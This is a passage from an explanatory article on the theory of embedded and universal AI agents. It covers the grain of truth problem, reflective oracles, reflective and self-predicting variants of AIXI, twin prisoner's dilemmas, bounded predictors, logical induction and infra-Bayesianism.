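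Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious predictor. It keeps a set of the most plausible hypotheses about the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set assigns. If three hypotheses give an action 0.3, 0.1 and 0, the action gets 0. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. A wide enough set contains the true hypothesis with high probability. When it does, the agent's divergence from the trusted people is never greater than its divergence from the predictor, so the agent cannot take an action that they would never take. In the imitation learner that the proposal builds on, the probability of asking for help falls to zero over time. But the method is as uncomputable as Solomonoff induction, and Cohen and colleagues know of no practical approximation they would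 trust where a mistake could be catastrophic.

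## Predictors that are missing from their own hypotheses

Joint AIXI has no general guarantee that it will learn to predict its percepts, because nobody knows of a hypothesis in its mixture that generates its actions. Ordinary AIXI has a similar problem with other agents. If its world contains a second AIXI, none of its hypotheses describes that world correctly. In both cases, realizability fails because the agent is more powerful than any of its hypotheses.

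### What a grain of truth guarantees

A Bayesian predictor has a grain of truth if it gives the true source some positive weight. Such a predictor comes to predict both the next bit and the whole future correctly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* states this in terms of total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two predictors give to any event, including events that depend on the entire infinite future. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that the distance between the predictor and the true source shrinks to zero with probability 1. The theorem doesn't require a stable world, so the data may come from other agents that are also learning.

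In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat the same game forever and always choose what is best given their beliefs. If each player's prior gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use, play eventually comes close to an ε-Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player could gain more than ε by changing only their own.

Sets of strategies that meet this condition are hard to find. Suppose two players each have a list of strategies that the other might use. Player 1's best strategy, given its beliefs about player 2, may be missing from player 2's list. Adding it changes player 2's beliefs and perhaps player 2's best strategy, which may then be missing from player 1's list. Adding that strategy changes player 1's beliefs, and so on. A satisfactory list must already contain the best strategies for players who expect their opponents to use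 strategies from the list. The grain of truth problem is to find a large list of this kind.

Small lists of strategies that contain their own best responses are easy to find. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes players who repeat this game and consider only strategies that cooperate until some fixed step, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. The best strategy against an opponent of this type is always also of this type, whatever the prior. But if the list also includes "tit for tat", which copies the opponent's last move, the best strategy may no longer be on it. A list of all possible strategies doesn't work either, because there are uncountably many and no prior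 can give each a positive weight.

### A world that defies its predictor

No predictor can include every world among its hypotheses. For any predictor, we can define a world that calculates the predictor's probabilities for the next bit and outputs the less likely bit, or a 0 if both are equally likely. At every step the predictor assigns the actual bit a probability of at most one half, so after n bits it has assigned the sequence a probability of at most 2^(−n).

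Suppose the predictor is a mixture that includes this world with a prior weight of one in a million. By dominance, the probability it gives to the sequence never falls below one in a million. But after 20 bits that probability is at most 1 in 1,048,576, which is a contradiction. Any positive weight eventually leads to the same contradiction. This is Putnam's construction without the assumption that the predictor is computable. For Solomonoff induction, it implies that the defiant world needs more computing power than any program in the mixture has.

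AIXI's hypotheses also leave out agents like itself. They are all lower semicomputable, but AIXI and the limit computable agents that come close to its reward are not. A world that contains a second AIXI is therefore outside AIXI's class of hypotheses. Two AIXIs might still learn to predict each other in some simple game, but the convergence theorem is no reason to expect it.

Giving the agents more computing power does not solve the problem, because each must then predict a more powerful agent. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's code. If player 1 is going to choose heads and player 2 predicts this, player 2 will choose tails. But if player 1 predicts that, it will choose tails too, which contradicts the assumption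 that it was going to choose heads. If the programs try to predict each other by running each other's code, they never finish. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a scene in *The Princess Bride*, where Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups Westley has poisoned by considering what Westley expects him to think.

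A player with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any ordinary program ever finishes, could predict an ordinary program. But an equally powerful opponent would have a halting oracle too, and the device only works on programs that don't use one.

Game theorists escape the regress by letting players randomise. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for each player to choose heads with probability one half. But game theory needs a list of players separate from its description of the world, whereas real players are physical objects in the world. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) looks for a way to treat players as an ordinary part of the environment.

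### Reflective oracles

They proposed an oracle that answers questions about machines that can consult the same oracle. Each question asks whether a machine T outputs 1 on input x with probability greater than p, a fraction between 0 and 1. T may toss coins and ask the oracle questions of its own. The oracle answers 1 for yes and 0 for no, and it may choose its answer at random, independently each time.

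Let P(T(x) = 1) be the probability that T outputs 1 when it runs with this oracle. In the version that Leike and colleagues use, the oracle is reflective if it meets two conditions for every T, x and p:

If P(T(x) = 1) > p, the oracle always answers 1.

If P(T(x) = 0) > 1 − p, the oracle always answers 0.

When neither condition applies, the oracle may give either answer or randomise between them with any probabilities. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer 1 if p is below 0.3 and 0 if p is above 0.5. If p is between 0.3 and 0.5, either answer is allowed.

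Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter version. For each machine and input, the oracle has a single threshold q. It answers 1 when p is below q and 0 when p is above q, and may randomise only when p equals q. In the example, q can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. If q is 0.4, the oracle answers as if the machine output 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6. This divides the missing probability between the two outputs, so the machine appears never to stall to anyone who consults the oracle.

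The obvious threat to such an oracle is a machine that asks about itself and does the opposite. A program can have access to its own code, so we can build a machine T that asks whether it outputs 1 with a probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0. Let r be the probability that the oracle answers 1. T then outputs 1 with probability 1 − r. There are three cases:

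- If r is below 1/2, T outputs 1 more than half of the time. The oracle must then always answer 1, so r would have to be 1.
- If r is above 1/2, T outputs 0 more than half of the time. The oracle must then always answer 0, so r would have to be 0.
- If r is exactly 1/2, T outputs 1 exactly half of the time. Neither condition applies, so the oracle may randomise, and there is no contradiction.

Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this question by tossing a fair coin. If T asked about a probability of 0.7 instead, the same reasoning would give r = 0.3, so T would output 1 exactly 70 per cent of the time.

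T could be designed to contradict the oracle by asking the same question many times and estimating r from the answers. But a finite number of random answers never determines r exactly, so the probability that T outputs 1 changes smoothly with r and doesn't jump over the value that makes the oracle's answers consistent with T's output. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that a single oracle can meet the conditions for all machines at once. Their proof is closely related to the proof that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium. For suitable finite sets of questions, they also constructed a game whose equilibria give the oracle's answers.

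An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions, 0 and 1. Let U₀ and U₁ be the expected utilities of the actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent builds a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(U₁ − U₀ + 1) / 2

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than one half. It then takes the action that the oracle names. If action 0 earns $20 and action 1 earns $15, and these have utilities of 1 and 0.75, the machine outputs 1 with probability 0.375. The oracle answers 0, so the agent takes the $20.

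The machine must simulate the world to compare actions, and that world may contain other agents of the same design. This causes no infinite loop because each simulated agent asks the oracle one question and acts on the answer. In matching pennies, if player 2 chose heads more than half the time, the oracle would have to make player 1 always choose heads. It would then have to make player 2 always choose tails, contradicting the assumption. The other unequal cases fail in the same way, so the oracle's answers are consistent only if both players choose heads exactly half the time. In general, agents of this kind play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on the questions they ask.

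### Solomonoff induction and AIXI with an oracle

*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) gives Solomonoff induction access to the oracle. A hypothesis is now a machine that reads the data so far, may consult the oracle, and outputs the next bit. Because machines can stall, the paper replaces each one with a machine that uses a binary search and never runs forever. The new machine starts with p = 0.5 and tosses a coin. On heads, it returns the oracle's answer to the question with the current p. On tails, it asks the same question, moves p up to 0.75 if the answer is 1 or down to 0.25 if it is 0, and tosses again. Each later move is half the size of the one before.

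If the threshold q is 0.3, the oracle's answers at p = 0.5, 0.25, 0.375, 0.3125, ... are 0, 1, 0, 0, ..., which are the binary digits of 0.3. The coin returns the first answer with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on, so the new machine outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

The predictor is another machine with access to the oracle. It draws a hypothesis at random from the prior and calculates the probability that the hypothesis would have produced the data so far. It accepts the hypothesis with that probability and otherwise starts again. It then outputs the next bit that the accepted hypothesis produces. This procedure outputs each bit with the probability given by Bayes' rule.

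The reflective predictor's hypotheses can now include worlds that contain the predictor itself. It converges to perfect predictions in every world that a machine with the oracle can compute. In one of these worlds, a machine queries the oracle to find which bit the predictor gives the lower probability, then outputs that bit. The predictor learns the correct probability, which is one half.

The earlier diagonal argument still holds for a world that has access to the predictor's exact probabilities and breaks ties in a fixed way. A world with only the oracle can't do this, because the oracle's answer at a tie is random. A world with a more powerful device might be able to, and if so, it remains outside the predictor's class.

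Reflective AIXI chooses actions with a mixture of the same type. Its hypotheses include worlds containing other reflective AIXIs, and if it learns that it is in one of them, it plays an approximate Nash equilibrium. But its own actions are still an external input to each hypothesis, so it can model other agents as powerful as itself, but it cannot model its own processor as the source of its choices.

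### Players that learn about one another

Leike and colleagues used the oracle to solve the grain of truth problem for a very large class. The class contains every environment that a machine with a given reflective oracle can compute, with the oracle filling in any missing probability. They proved that the class includes a Bayesian mixture over itself, and that every environment in the class has an optimal policy that a machine with the oracle can carry out. The policy of a Bayesian agent that uses this mixture is therefore also computable with the oracle. A world that contains several such agents, joined by any computable rules, is also in the class.

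An optimal policy never needs to randomise, but the optimal policies that are computable with the oracle usually do. Without the oracle, the agent would have to detect whether two expected rewards are exactly equal, which no finite calculation to a limited precision can establish. The agent can instead query the oracle, which always returns the better action if there is one and may answer at random if the two are equally good.

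The original proof that reflective oracles exist gave no way to find one. Leike and colleagues describe a search that approximates one by working through a list of all possible questions. At stage k, it assigns tentative answer probabilities, in multiples of 2^(−k), to the first k questions, then runs the machines in those questions for k steps to check whether the assignments violate the oracle's conditions. If they pass, it tries to refine them and add another question. If no refinement passes, it goes back and changes an earlier assignment. Since a complete reflective oracle exists, the search never runs out of possibilities, and it revises each assignment only finitely often, so the resulting oracle is limit computable.

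A reflective oracle answers questions about what machines will output, but it can't solve the halting problem because its random answers leave out the information needed to decide whether a machine halts.

A grain of truth is not enough for good play when the agents don't know which game they are playing. Leike and colleagues return to matching pennies, this time with two agents who don't know that they have an opponent. Dogmatic priors make player 1 repeat heads, heads, tails and player 2 always choose heads, so player 1 wins two rounds in three and player 2 wins the other. Both have a grain of truth and correctly predict the results of the actions they take. Either could win every round by changing its strategy, but each expects a deviation to lead to zero reward forever.

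Thompson sampling also fixes this failure. If all the agents use it, the probability that each is within ε of its best possible response tends to 1 in any computable game. They don't need to know the rules or that the other agents exist. They may still have poor plans for situations that never arise, because they get no evidence about those.

Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, consider the 2016 result an incomplete answer to Kalai and Lehrer. That work focused on unknown games and did not prove that ordinary Bayesian players converge in known ones. The 2025 paper proves that players who know the rules of a computable repeated game, and have suitable priors over all strategies computable with the oracle, almost surely come close to an ε-Nash equilibrium. They don't have to assume that their opponents are Bayesian. In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current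 round end up choosing heads about half the time, although Bayesian reasoning never requires them to randomise.

The new class does not meet one of the conditions used in older proofs that such convergence is impossible. John Nachbar proved that no class of strategies can meet all of a certain set of conditions. One of them requires that for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic one that always chooses an action to which the randomising strategy gives more than some fixed probability. The new class, however, contains a strategy that, at step t, queries the oracle for what the t-th machine on a list of all machines would do, and then does the opposite. Every deterministic machine is somewhere on the list, so the strategy is certain to differ from it at the corresponding step.

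Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued differently. If someone adds a tiny random amount to each player's rewards, two actions will almost never have exactly equal value. Rational players then have no reason to randomise, and in matching pennies a player who doesn't randomise can be exploited by any opponent who learns to predict it. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and so doesn't allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the rewards. The oracle can also adjust how it completes stalled machines, which shifts the players' beliefs just enough to make two actions exactly equal in value. This answer is valid, but it makes convergence depend on an oracle that fine-tunes the players' beliefs.

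### Agents that predict their own choices

The same tools apply to an agent that tries to predict itself. AIXI doesn't need to, because it works out the best plan for its entire future at every step and then discards the plan. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) presented an alternative agent that learns from its own past choices. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero already did something similar by training a neural network to predict the moves their own search would recommend.

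The agent, Self-AIXI, has a mixture over environments, as in AIXI, and a separate mixture over policies, ζ, which predicts the agent's own actions. At each step, Self-AIXI takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that it will act as ζ predicts from then on. The chosen action is at least as good as the one ζ predicted. ζ then learns from this action, so it comes to predict any improvement, and the next choice can improve on that. In experiments with simple approximations, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

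Catt and colleagues proved that the expected gap between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's shrinks to zero under two assumptions. One is another grain of truth condition, which requires Self-AIXI's own policy to be among the policies in ζ. They gave no example of a policy class that meets this condition. Wyeth and colleagues later showed that the class of all policies computable with a reflective oracle meets it.

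The other assumption, "sensible off-policy", concerns how much the agent would lose by acting as ζ predicts instead of optimally. The expected loss must not be much greater after the worst action the agent could take now than after the actions it actually takes. With a discount factor of 0.9, it may be at most about 11 per cent greater. Catt and colleagues conjecture that this holds except in some exotic cases. Wyeth objects that it practically assumes the conclusion, and illustrates this with an example called "sink or swim".

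An agent on an island wants to reach another one. It swims very well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown. Suppose staying is worth 0.5, reaching the other island 1 and drowning 0, so the best plan is to jump in and swim. AIXI assumes that it will choose well later, so it values jumping at 1 and jumps. A self-predicting agent has to predict whether it would swim once in the water. If it gives itself only a 40 per cent chance of swimming, it values jumping at 0.4 and stays.

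Once in the water, the agent would compare 1 with 0 and choose to swim, but it never jumps and so never finds this out. Its untested belief about itself has the same effect as a dogmatic prior about the world. The "sensible off-policy" assumption excludes this case by requiring, in effect, that the agent already knows it would swim.

A designer could make the agent trust itself by having it plan all its actions in advance, but the agent would then ignore the possibility of a fault changing them. An agent whose limbs sometimes fail in cold water has good reason to doubt itself and not jump in, but the same doubt also stops an agent that could swim safely.

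Wyeth proposes self-reflective AIXI, which applies reflective Solomonoff induction to the combined sequence of actions and percepts. The agent chooses only its next action and predicts its later actions and its percepts. Its policy is computable with the oracle, so if its environment is also computable this way, one of its hypotheses correctly describes its whole history. This removes joint AIXI's convergence problem.

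Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, while self-reflective AIXI combines them. But with the oracle, the probabilities the two designs give any history differ by at most a constant factor. Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is part of its world, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is not. Their priors differ, but enough evidence can overcome the difference.

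Wyeth also announced a theorem about self-trust, according to which an agent in a deterministic environment will act almost optimally if it is nearly certain of the true environment and of its own policy. He has since marked the theorem as broken, because the proof didn't account for the fact that the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. He doubts that the theorem is true as stated, but thinks a special kind of oracle might fix it.

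Sink or swim shows how it can fail. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent certain that it follows its actual policy, which is to stay ashore. That hypothesis assigns zero probability to jumping. To evaluate jumping, the agent conditions on having jumped, which rules the hypothesis out and leaves only the other 1 per cent of its beliefs. If those hypotheses predict that it would sink, jumping looks fatal, so the agent stays ashore and never reaches the better island, even though it is right about its policy.

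### Playing against a copy

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, written mainly by researchers at Google, also treats the agent as part of its world. Its embedded Bayesian agents consider hypotheses about whole universes, including themselves and any other agents. Like joint AIXI, they update on their own actions as well as their percepts and follow evidential decision theory.

The twin prisoner's dilemma shows what difference this makes. An agent plays against an exact copy of itself, with these payoffs to the agent (the figures are invented):

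| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

An agent that treats the twin's choice as independent of its own should defect, since defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the twin cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the twin defects. The twin reasons the same way, so both get 1. An embedded agent may instead believe the twin will make the same choice with some probability s. Cooperating is then worth 3s and defecting is worth s + 5(1 − s), so cooperating is better whenever s is greater than 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If both agents are sure they will choose alike, both cooperate and get 3.

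Critics of evidential decision theory would reply that the agent's choice doesn't cause the twin's, so the agent would do better by defecting whatever the twin does. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defends the evidential view on the grounds that similarity between agents is a fact about the world that a good predictor should use. AI systems that share a base model are one example of similar agents.

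The universal prior leads agents to expect such similarities. Suppose that an agent's program takes 1,000 bits. Describing a universe with two unrelated agents of this size takes about 2,000 bits, while describing one with two copies of the same agent takes about 1,000, plus perhaps 20 for an instruction to use the program twice. The universe with copies therefore starts with about 2^980 times as much weight. The agent expects its opponent to be similar without being told, though it will stop expecting this if the opponent behaves differently.

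The paper defines two kinds of equilibrium for such agents. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs about the universe, including how its choices are linked to those of other agents. An embedded equilibrium also requires the agents to take their true similarities into account. The main theorem is that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth converge to approximate subjective embedded equilibria. They converge towards embedded equilibria only under further conditions.

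The theorem therefore permits cooperation between twins but doesn't guarantee it. Twins that always defect get plenty of evidence about defecting but none about what would happen if they cooperated, so a pessimistic prior about cooperation can keep them defecting, just as pessimism keeps the swimmer ashore.

To supply the grain of truth, the paper extends reflective oracles to whole universes. It also proves that an alternative exists, the reflective universal inductor. This is a universal predictor that programs in its own hypothesis class can consult, so it can make consistent predictions about universes whose inhabitants use it.

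### Which oracle, and who could consult it

There are many reflective oracles, and they give different answers. Suppose two drivers approach each other, and each must keep left or right. They pass safely if they make the same choice. One reflective oracle makes both keep left, another makes both keep right, and a third makes each toss a coin. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that for every Nash equilibrium of a game like this, some reflective oracle makes the players follow it. The theory therefore does not explain how the drivers settle on a side, because the choice of oracle determines the outcome. If one driver used the first oracle and the other used the second, they would crash, and each driver's oracle would have mispredicted the other driver.

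All the results about several agents assume that every agent consults the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify this for independent players, but suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to accept for an agent that predicts only itself and its environment, since it can use one oracle for all its beliefs. The convergence theorem applies even if the environment doesn't use the oracle.

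The choice of oracle also affects which worlds the agent can learn. A reflective oracle can complete stalled machines in any way, so its answers about them can encode almost any information. For any probability measure, some reflective oracle makes it computable, though only some reflective oracles are limit computable. The class contains every ordinary computable measure whichever oracle the agent has, but nobody knows whether the classes for all oracles share any other measures.

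No physical machine could consult a reflective oracle. The search that Leike and colleagues describe approaches one only in the limit. A program that stops this search after a fixed time is an ordinary computable predictor, so another program can do the opposite of what it predicts. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that someone could do this to a predictor in the real world. They conclude that real systems that predict other predictors will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts, such as the output of a program they don't have time to run.

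## Belief when the world is too large to compute

A designer who needs a predictor that can run in practice can't rely on a reflective oracle, but might restrict the hypotheses. Solomonoff induction considers programs of every length and sets no limit on how long each can run, so the obvious restriction is to cap both length and running time.

### A limit that excludes the predictor's own world

Soares considers a predictor that uses only programs of at most l bits, each running for at most t steps between observations. Suppose this predictor is a computer in a room. It has to run all those programs to make each prediction, which takes more than t steps. A full simulation of the room has to include the predictor's calculations, so it also takes more than t steps per observation. None of the predictor's programs can therefore fully simulate the room, and the predictor assigns zero probability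 to its own existence. Raising t doesn't help, because the predictor's running time rises with it.

There are more than 10^300 programs of 1,000 bits, so if l is 1,000, the predictor may need more than 10^300 times as many steps as its largest hypothesis.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which sets out the theory of AIXI, gives computation times of this order for two bounded versions of AIXI. One keeps the mixture but admits only programs within the limits on length l and time t. It takes about 2^l · t computation steps per decision if it looks one step ahead, and each further step of lookahead multiplies that number by the number of possible actions and percepts. This version outperforms only agents that plan by brute force within time t. In chess, a brute-force player with a reasonable time limit plays very badly.

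The other version is AIXItl, which uses only programs that provably never overestimate their own reward. It also takes about 2^l · t steps per decision. Before its first decision, it must check every possible proof up to some length, which usually takes much longer than all later decisions because a proof about a program tends to be much longer than the program. In return, AIXItl's justified estimate of its reward is at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has such a proof. The guarantee does not cover a program that performs well but has no such proof. AIXItl can also switch programs mid-task, so one program may have to continue a chess game that another began with a different plan.

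Whether a probability of zero does harm depends on what the predictor has to predict. If it predicts the outdoor temperature, a short weather model may do well without simulating the computer it runs on. Dominance still holds under the limits, so the predictor's total loss exceeds that of its best hypothesis by at most l bits. But if people read its forecasts and respond to them, the observations depend on its own calculations, and even its best hypothesis may predict poorly.

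When no hypothesis is true, more data can make a Bayesian predictor more confident without making it more accurate. Suppose a coin is fair, but the predictor considers only two hypotheses, that heads comes up 60 per cent of the time and that it comes up 40 per cent of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, a lead of 100 for heads or tails is ordinary, and it gives odds of about 4 × 10^17 to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis. If the other side later takes a similar lead, the predictor becomes just as certain of the other false hypothesis.

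A third hypothesis would solve the problem for this coin. But Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent smaller than its world may be unable to store even one hypothesis that is correct in every detail. They conclude that such an agent needs a kind of reasoning that doesn't fit the standard Bayesian framework.

### Approximations that may never agree

Putnam's argument applies to every computable predictor. To generate a sequence that defeats a predictor, a program needs only the predictor's own code and a few more instructions, so a 10,000-bit predictor fails on a sequence whose complexity is barely over 10,000 bits. Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, notes that practical methods such as Lempel–Ziv compression learn some complex sequences but not others. Putnam's argument shows that no improvement can remove this limitation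 entirely.

Neth (2022) argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* that two standard defences of Solomonoff induction are incompatible. Critics object that the choice of universal machine is arbitrary, and defenders answer that predictors based on different machines almost surely converge with enough data. Critics also object that the method is uncomputable, and defenders answer that we can use computable approximations. But according to Neth, computable approximations need not converge with one another, so the second answer undermines the first.

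For example, one prior might treat every bit as the toss of a fair coin, while another gives a probability of 1 to every bit being 0. If the data are an endless series of 0s, the first prior gives the next 0 a probability of one half forever, while the second gives it a probability of 1. These priors are too crude to serve as approximations to Solomonoff induction, but serious approximations can have the same problem, because for any computable prior, Putnam's construction produces a computable sequence to which that prior assigns a probability of zero. A different approximation may give that sequence a positive probability. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart (2018) proved that if one prior gives a positive probability to something to which another gives zero, the first must also give a positive probability to the same data driving the two towards complete disagreement.

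Defenders of Solomonoff induction could accept only approximations that agree about what is impossible. These would then all rule out certain computable sequences from the start. Doing so assumes more about the world than that it is computable, which the method was meant to avoid.

A referee for Neth's paper suggested another solution, in which an agent adopts the universal prior itself and uses approximations only to calculate and report that prior's probabilities. Neth grants that this would solve the problem but doubts that anyone can do it. A physical agent can apparently represent and act on only a computable prior, so the approximation is the only prior it has.

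A similar problem arises for the view that Solomonoff induction is a gold standard, which practical methods should approach even if they never reach it. Sterkenburg observes that any computable method counts as an approximation for some choice of universal machine and limits, because we can design the machine to run only that method within the limits. Advice to approximate the ideal therefore favours no method over another, and Sterkenburg thinks it amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible.

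These arguments are about what can be guaranteed. Two sensible approximations may still agree about everything a real agent encounters, but if they do, it is because they share assumptions, not because the ideal they approximate is universal.

### Uncertainty about the results of calculations

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes how AIXI would decrypt a secret message. RSA, a common encryption system, uses a public number that is the product of two large primes, and anyone who knows the primes can read the message. The public number determines the primes and the decryption rule is short, so AIXI has very little to learn and finds the task easy. A real computer could take longer than the age of the universe to find the primes. AIXI always knows what a given program will output, even when it is uncertain which program describes its world.

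Real agents are often uncertain about the results of computations they cannot finish. The 10^100th decimal digit of π has a definite value, and a short program would eventually print it. Someone who cannot run the program for long enough should presumably assign a probability of 1/10 to the digit being a 7. Uncertainty about a statement whose truth depends only on calculation or proof is called logical uncertainty.

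Standard probability theory does not allow for logical uncertainty. Coherent probabilities assign 1 to every logical truth, and an agent that accepts the axioms of arithmetic must also assign 1 to everything that follows from them. The agent would have to know every theorem, but no algorithm can decide in general which statements are theorems. Soares suggested in 2015 that a version of Solomonoff induction with logical uncertainty might suit an embedded agent, but added that no satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty existed.

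### A market in mathematical statements

The best-known theory appeared a year later, when Scott Garrabrant, Soares and three colleagues published *Logical Induction* (2016). It allows probabilities to be incoherent at times, but requires that nobody with limited computing power be able to make unlimited money by betting against them.

In their model, an algorithm publishes prices between 0 and 1 for mathematical statements every day. The price of a statement is its probability, and a share is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A separate program works through the consequences of a set of axioms, such as those of arithmetic, and eventually proves every theorem. Traders are programs that read the prices and place orders. A trader must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously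 with the prices, so a tiny change in a price cannot turn a large purchase into a large sale.

The value of a trader's shares depends on which statements are true, and on any given day many of them are still undecided. We therefore consider every way of marking statements true or false that does not contradict the theorems proved so far, and calculate what the trader's holdings would be worth under each. Collect these values over all days:

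{ value of the holdings after day n if W is correct : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W fits the theorems proved by day n }

The trader exploits the market if this set has a lower bound but no upper bound, so that the trader risks a limited sum for a chance at unlimited gain. An algorithm meets the logical induction criterion if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

Suppose that on day n the market sets a price for the statement that the 10^n-th decimal digit of π is a 7. The usual methods of computing that digit take time exponential in n, so no efficient trader can use them on the day. If the price were always 0.15, a trader that sold one share in each of 1,000 such statements would collect $150 and, if the digits behave like random ones, pay out about $100. It could limit its risk by staking only part of its money and waiting for proofs to settle its old bets, while its possible profit would have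 no limit. The criterion forbids this combination. If no efficient trader can find a pattern in these digits, the price must therefore converge to 0.10.

Traders also enforce relations between statements whose truth nobody knows yet. For example, an uncomputed digit has ten possible values. If the prices of shares in those values add up to $1.20, a trader can sell one share in each and keep $0.20, because exactly one share will pay out $1. The market therefore learns to make such prices add up to $1 long before anyone computes the digit.

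Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can meet the criterion. The algorithm simulates a growing list of traders, gives each a budget, and searches for prices at which their combined orders can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. Such prices exist because the orders vary continuously with the prices, much as a reflective oracle can be consistent because its answers are randomised.

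The criterion implies that every price converges and that the limits form a coherent set of probabilities. A statement that the axioms cannot disprove has a limiting price above zero. If an efficient program lists an endless series of theorems, the market eventually prices each new theorem near 1 by the time it is listed, even when its proof takes far longer to find. For a sequence of observations about which the axioms imply nothing, the limiting prices give each possible beginning at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the universal prior gives it.

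A logical inductor is computable, so Putnam's argument still applies, and some sequence always goes against the inductor's prices. But generating that sequence requires running the inductor, which takes more time than any efficient trader has. The criterion requires only that no efficient trader can do unboundedly better than the inductor, so it allows the inductor to fail on this sequence.

### What an agent would still lack

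An inductor that no efficient trader can exploit cannot itself be efficient. Wyeth writes that the best proposals for assigning probabilities to calculations beat all polynomial-time heuristics but take exponential time themselves. Logical induction does no better, so an embedded agent could not run it at a useful scale, even though it is computable.

The guarantees also apply only in the long run. A market that meets the criterion would still meet it if its prices on the first billion days were nonsense, because traders could make only a finite profit from those days.

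No algorithm can calculate, for every statement, how long to wait until its price is reliable. Suppose one could calculate, for each statement, a day from which its price stays within 1/4 of its limit. The price on that day would then separate the provable statements, priced above one half, from the disprovable ones, priced below it. Logicians have proved that no algorithm can separate these two groups for the usual axioms of arithmetic.

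Choosing between actions raises a further difficulty, which Demski and Garrabrant illustrate with the five-and-ten problem. An agent that wants as much money as possible can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program and searches for proofs about how much money each choice would bring. If it proves that taking the $5 bill brings more, it takes the $5 bill. If the search ends without such a proof, it takes the $10 bill.

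If the agent found a proof of the statement "if the agent takes the $5 bill it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 bill it gets nothing", it would take the $5 bill. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second half, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. A proof of the statement would therefore make it true. By Löb's theorem, whenever the axioms prove that a proof of some statement would make it true, they also prove the statement. So the proof exists, and more time to think does not correct the mistake, because an agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5 bill.

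A market uses prices instead of proofs, but its prices can be wrong in a similar way. A bet on what an action would bring pays out only if the agent takes the action. If the agent never takes the $10 bill, no trader can profit by correcting a price that implies the bill is worthless. Occasional random choices would settle these bets, but the agent might take a fatal action by chance. In 2019, Demski and Garrabrant still listed logical uncertainty among the major open problems for embedded agents, although Garrabrant had led the work on logical induction.

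### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Another approach accepts that an agent will never have a complete model and uses incomplete ones. Since 2020 Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed this idea as infra-Bayesianism. It relies on Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which there is no basis for assigning probabilities.

A Bayesian hypothesis gives one probability distribution over the outcomes of each action, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of distributions, called a credal set. The outcomes may follow any distribution in the set, and which one they follow may change in response to the agent's behaviour. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot. Ordinary probabilities may describe the robot's own movements and the objects it handles fairly well. The people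 in the house are harder to predict, partly because they react to the robot, so the hypothesis gives a range of possibilities for their behaviour.

The agent judges each action by the worst distribution in the set. If hypothesis h allows the distributions h(x) after action x, and r is the reward, then

v(x) = the minimum of E[r] over all distributions in h(x)

and the value V of the hypothesis is the highest v(x) that any action offers.

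Suppose every second bit in a sequence follows a simple rule, while a process too large for the agent to model produces the others. The agent's computer has room for two ordinary hypotheses. Hypothesis A predicts the regular bits with certainty and treats the irregular ones as coin tosses. Hypothesis B is a rough model that predicts every bit with 90 per cent confidence and is right 90 per cent of the time. For each pair of one regular and one irregular bit, A has a log loss of 1 bit, all of it from the irregular bit. B has an average log loss of 0.469 bits on each, or 0.938 per pair. After 1,000 pairs, the odds have moved towards B by a factor of about 2^62.

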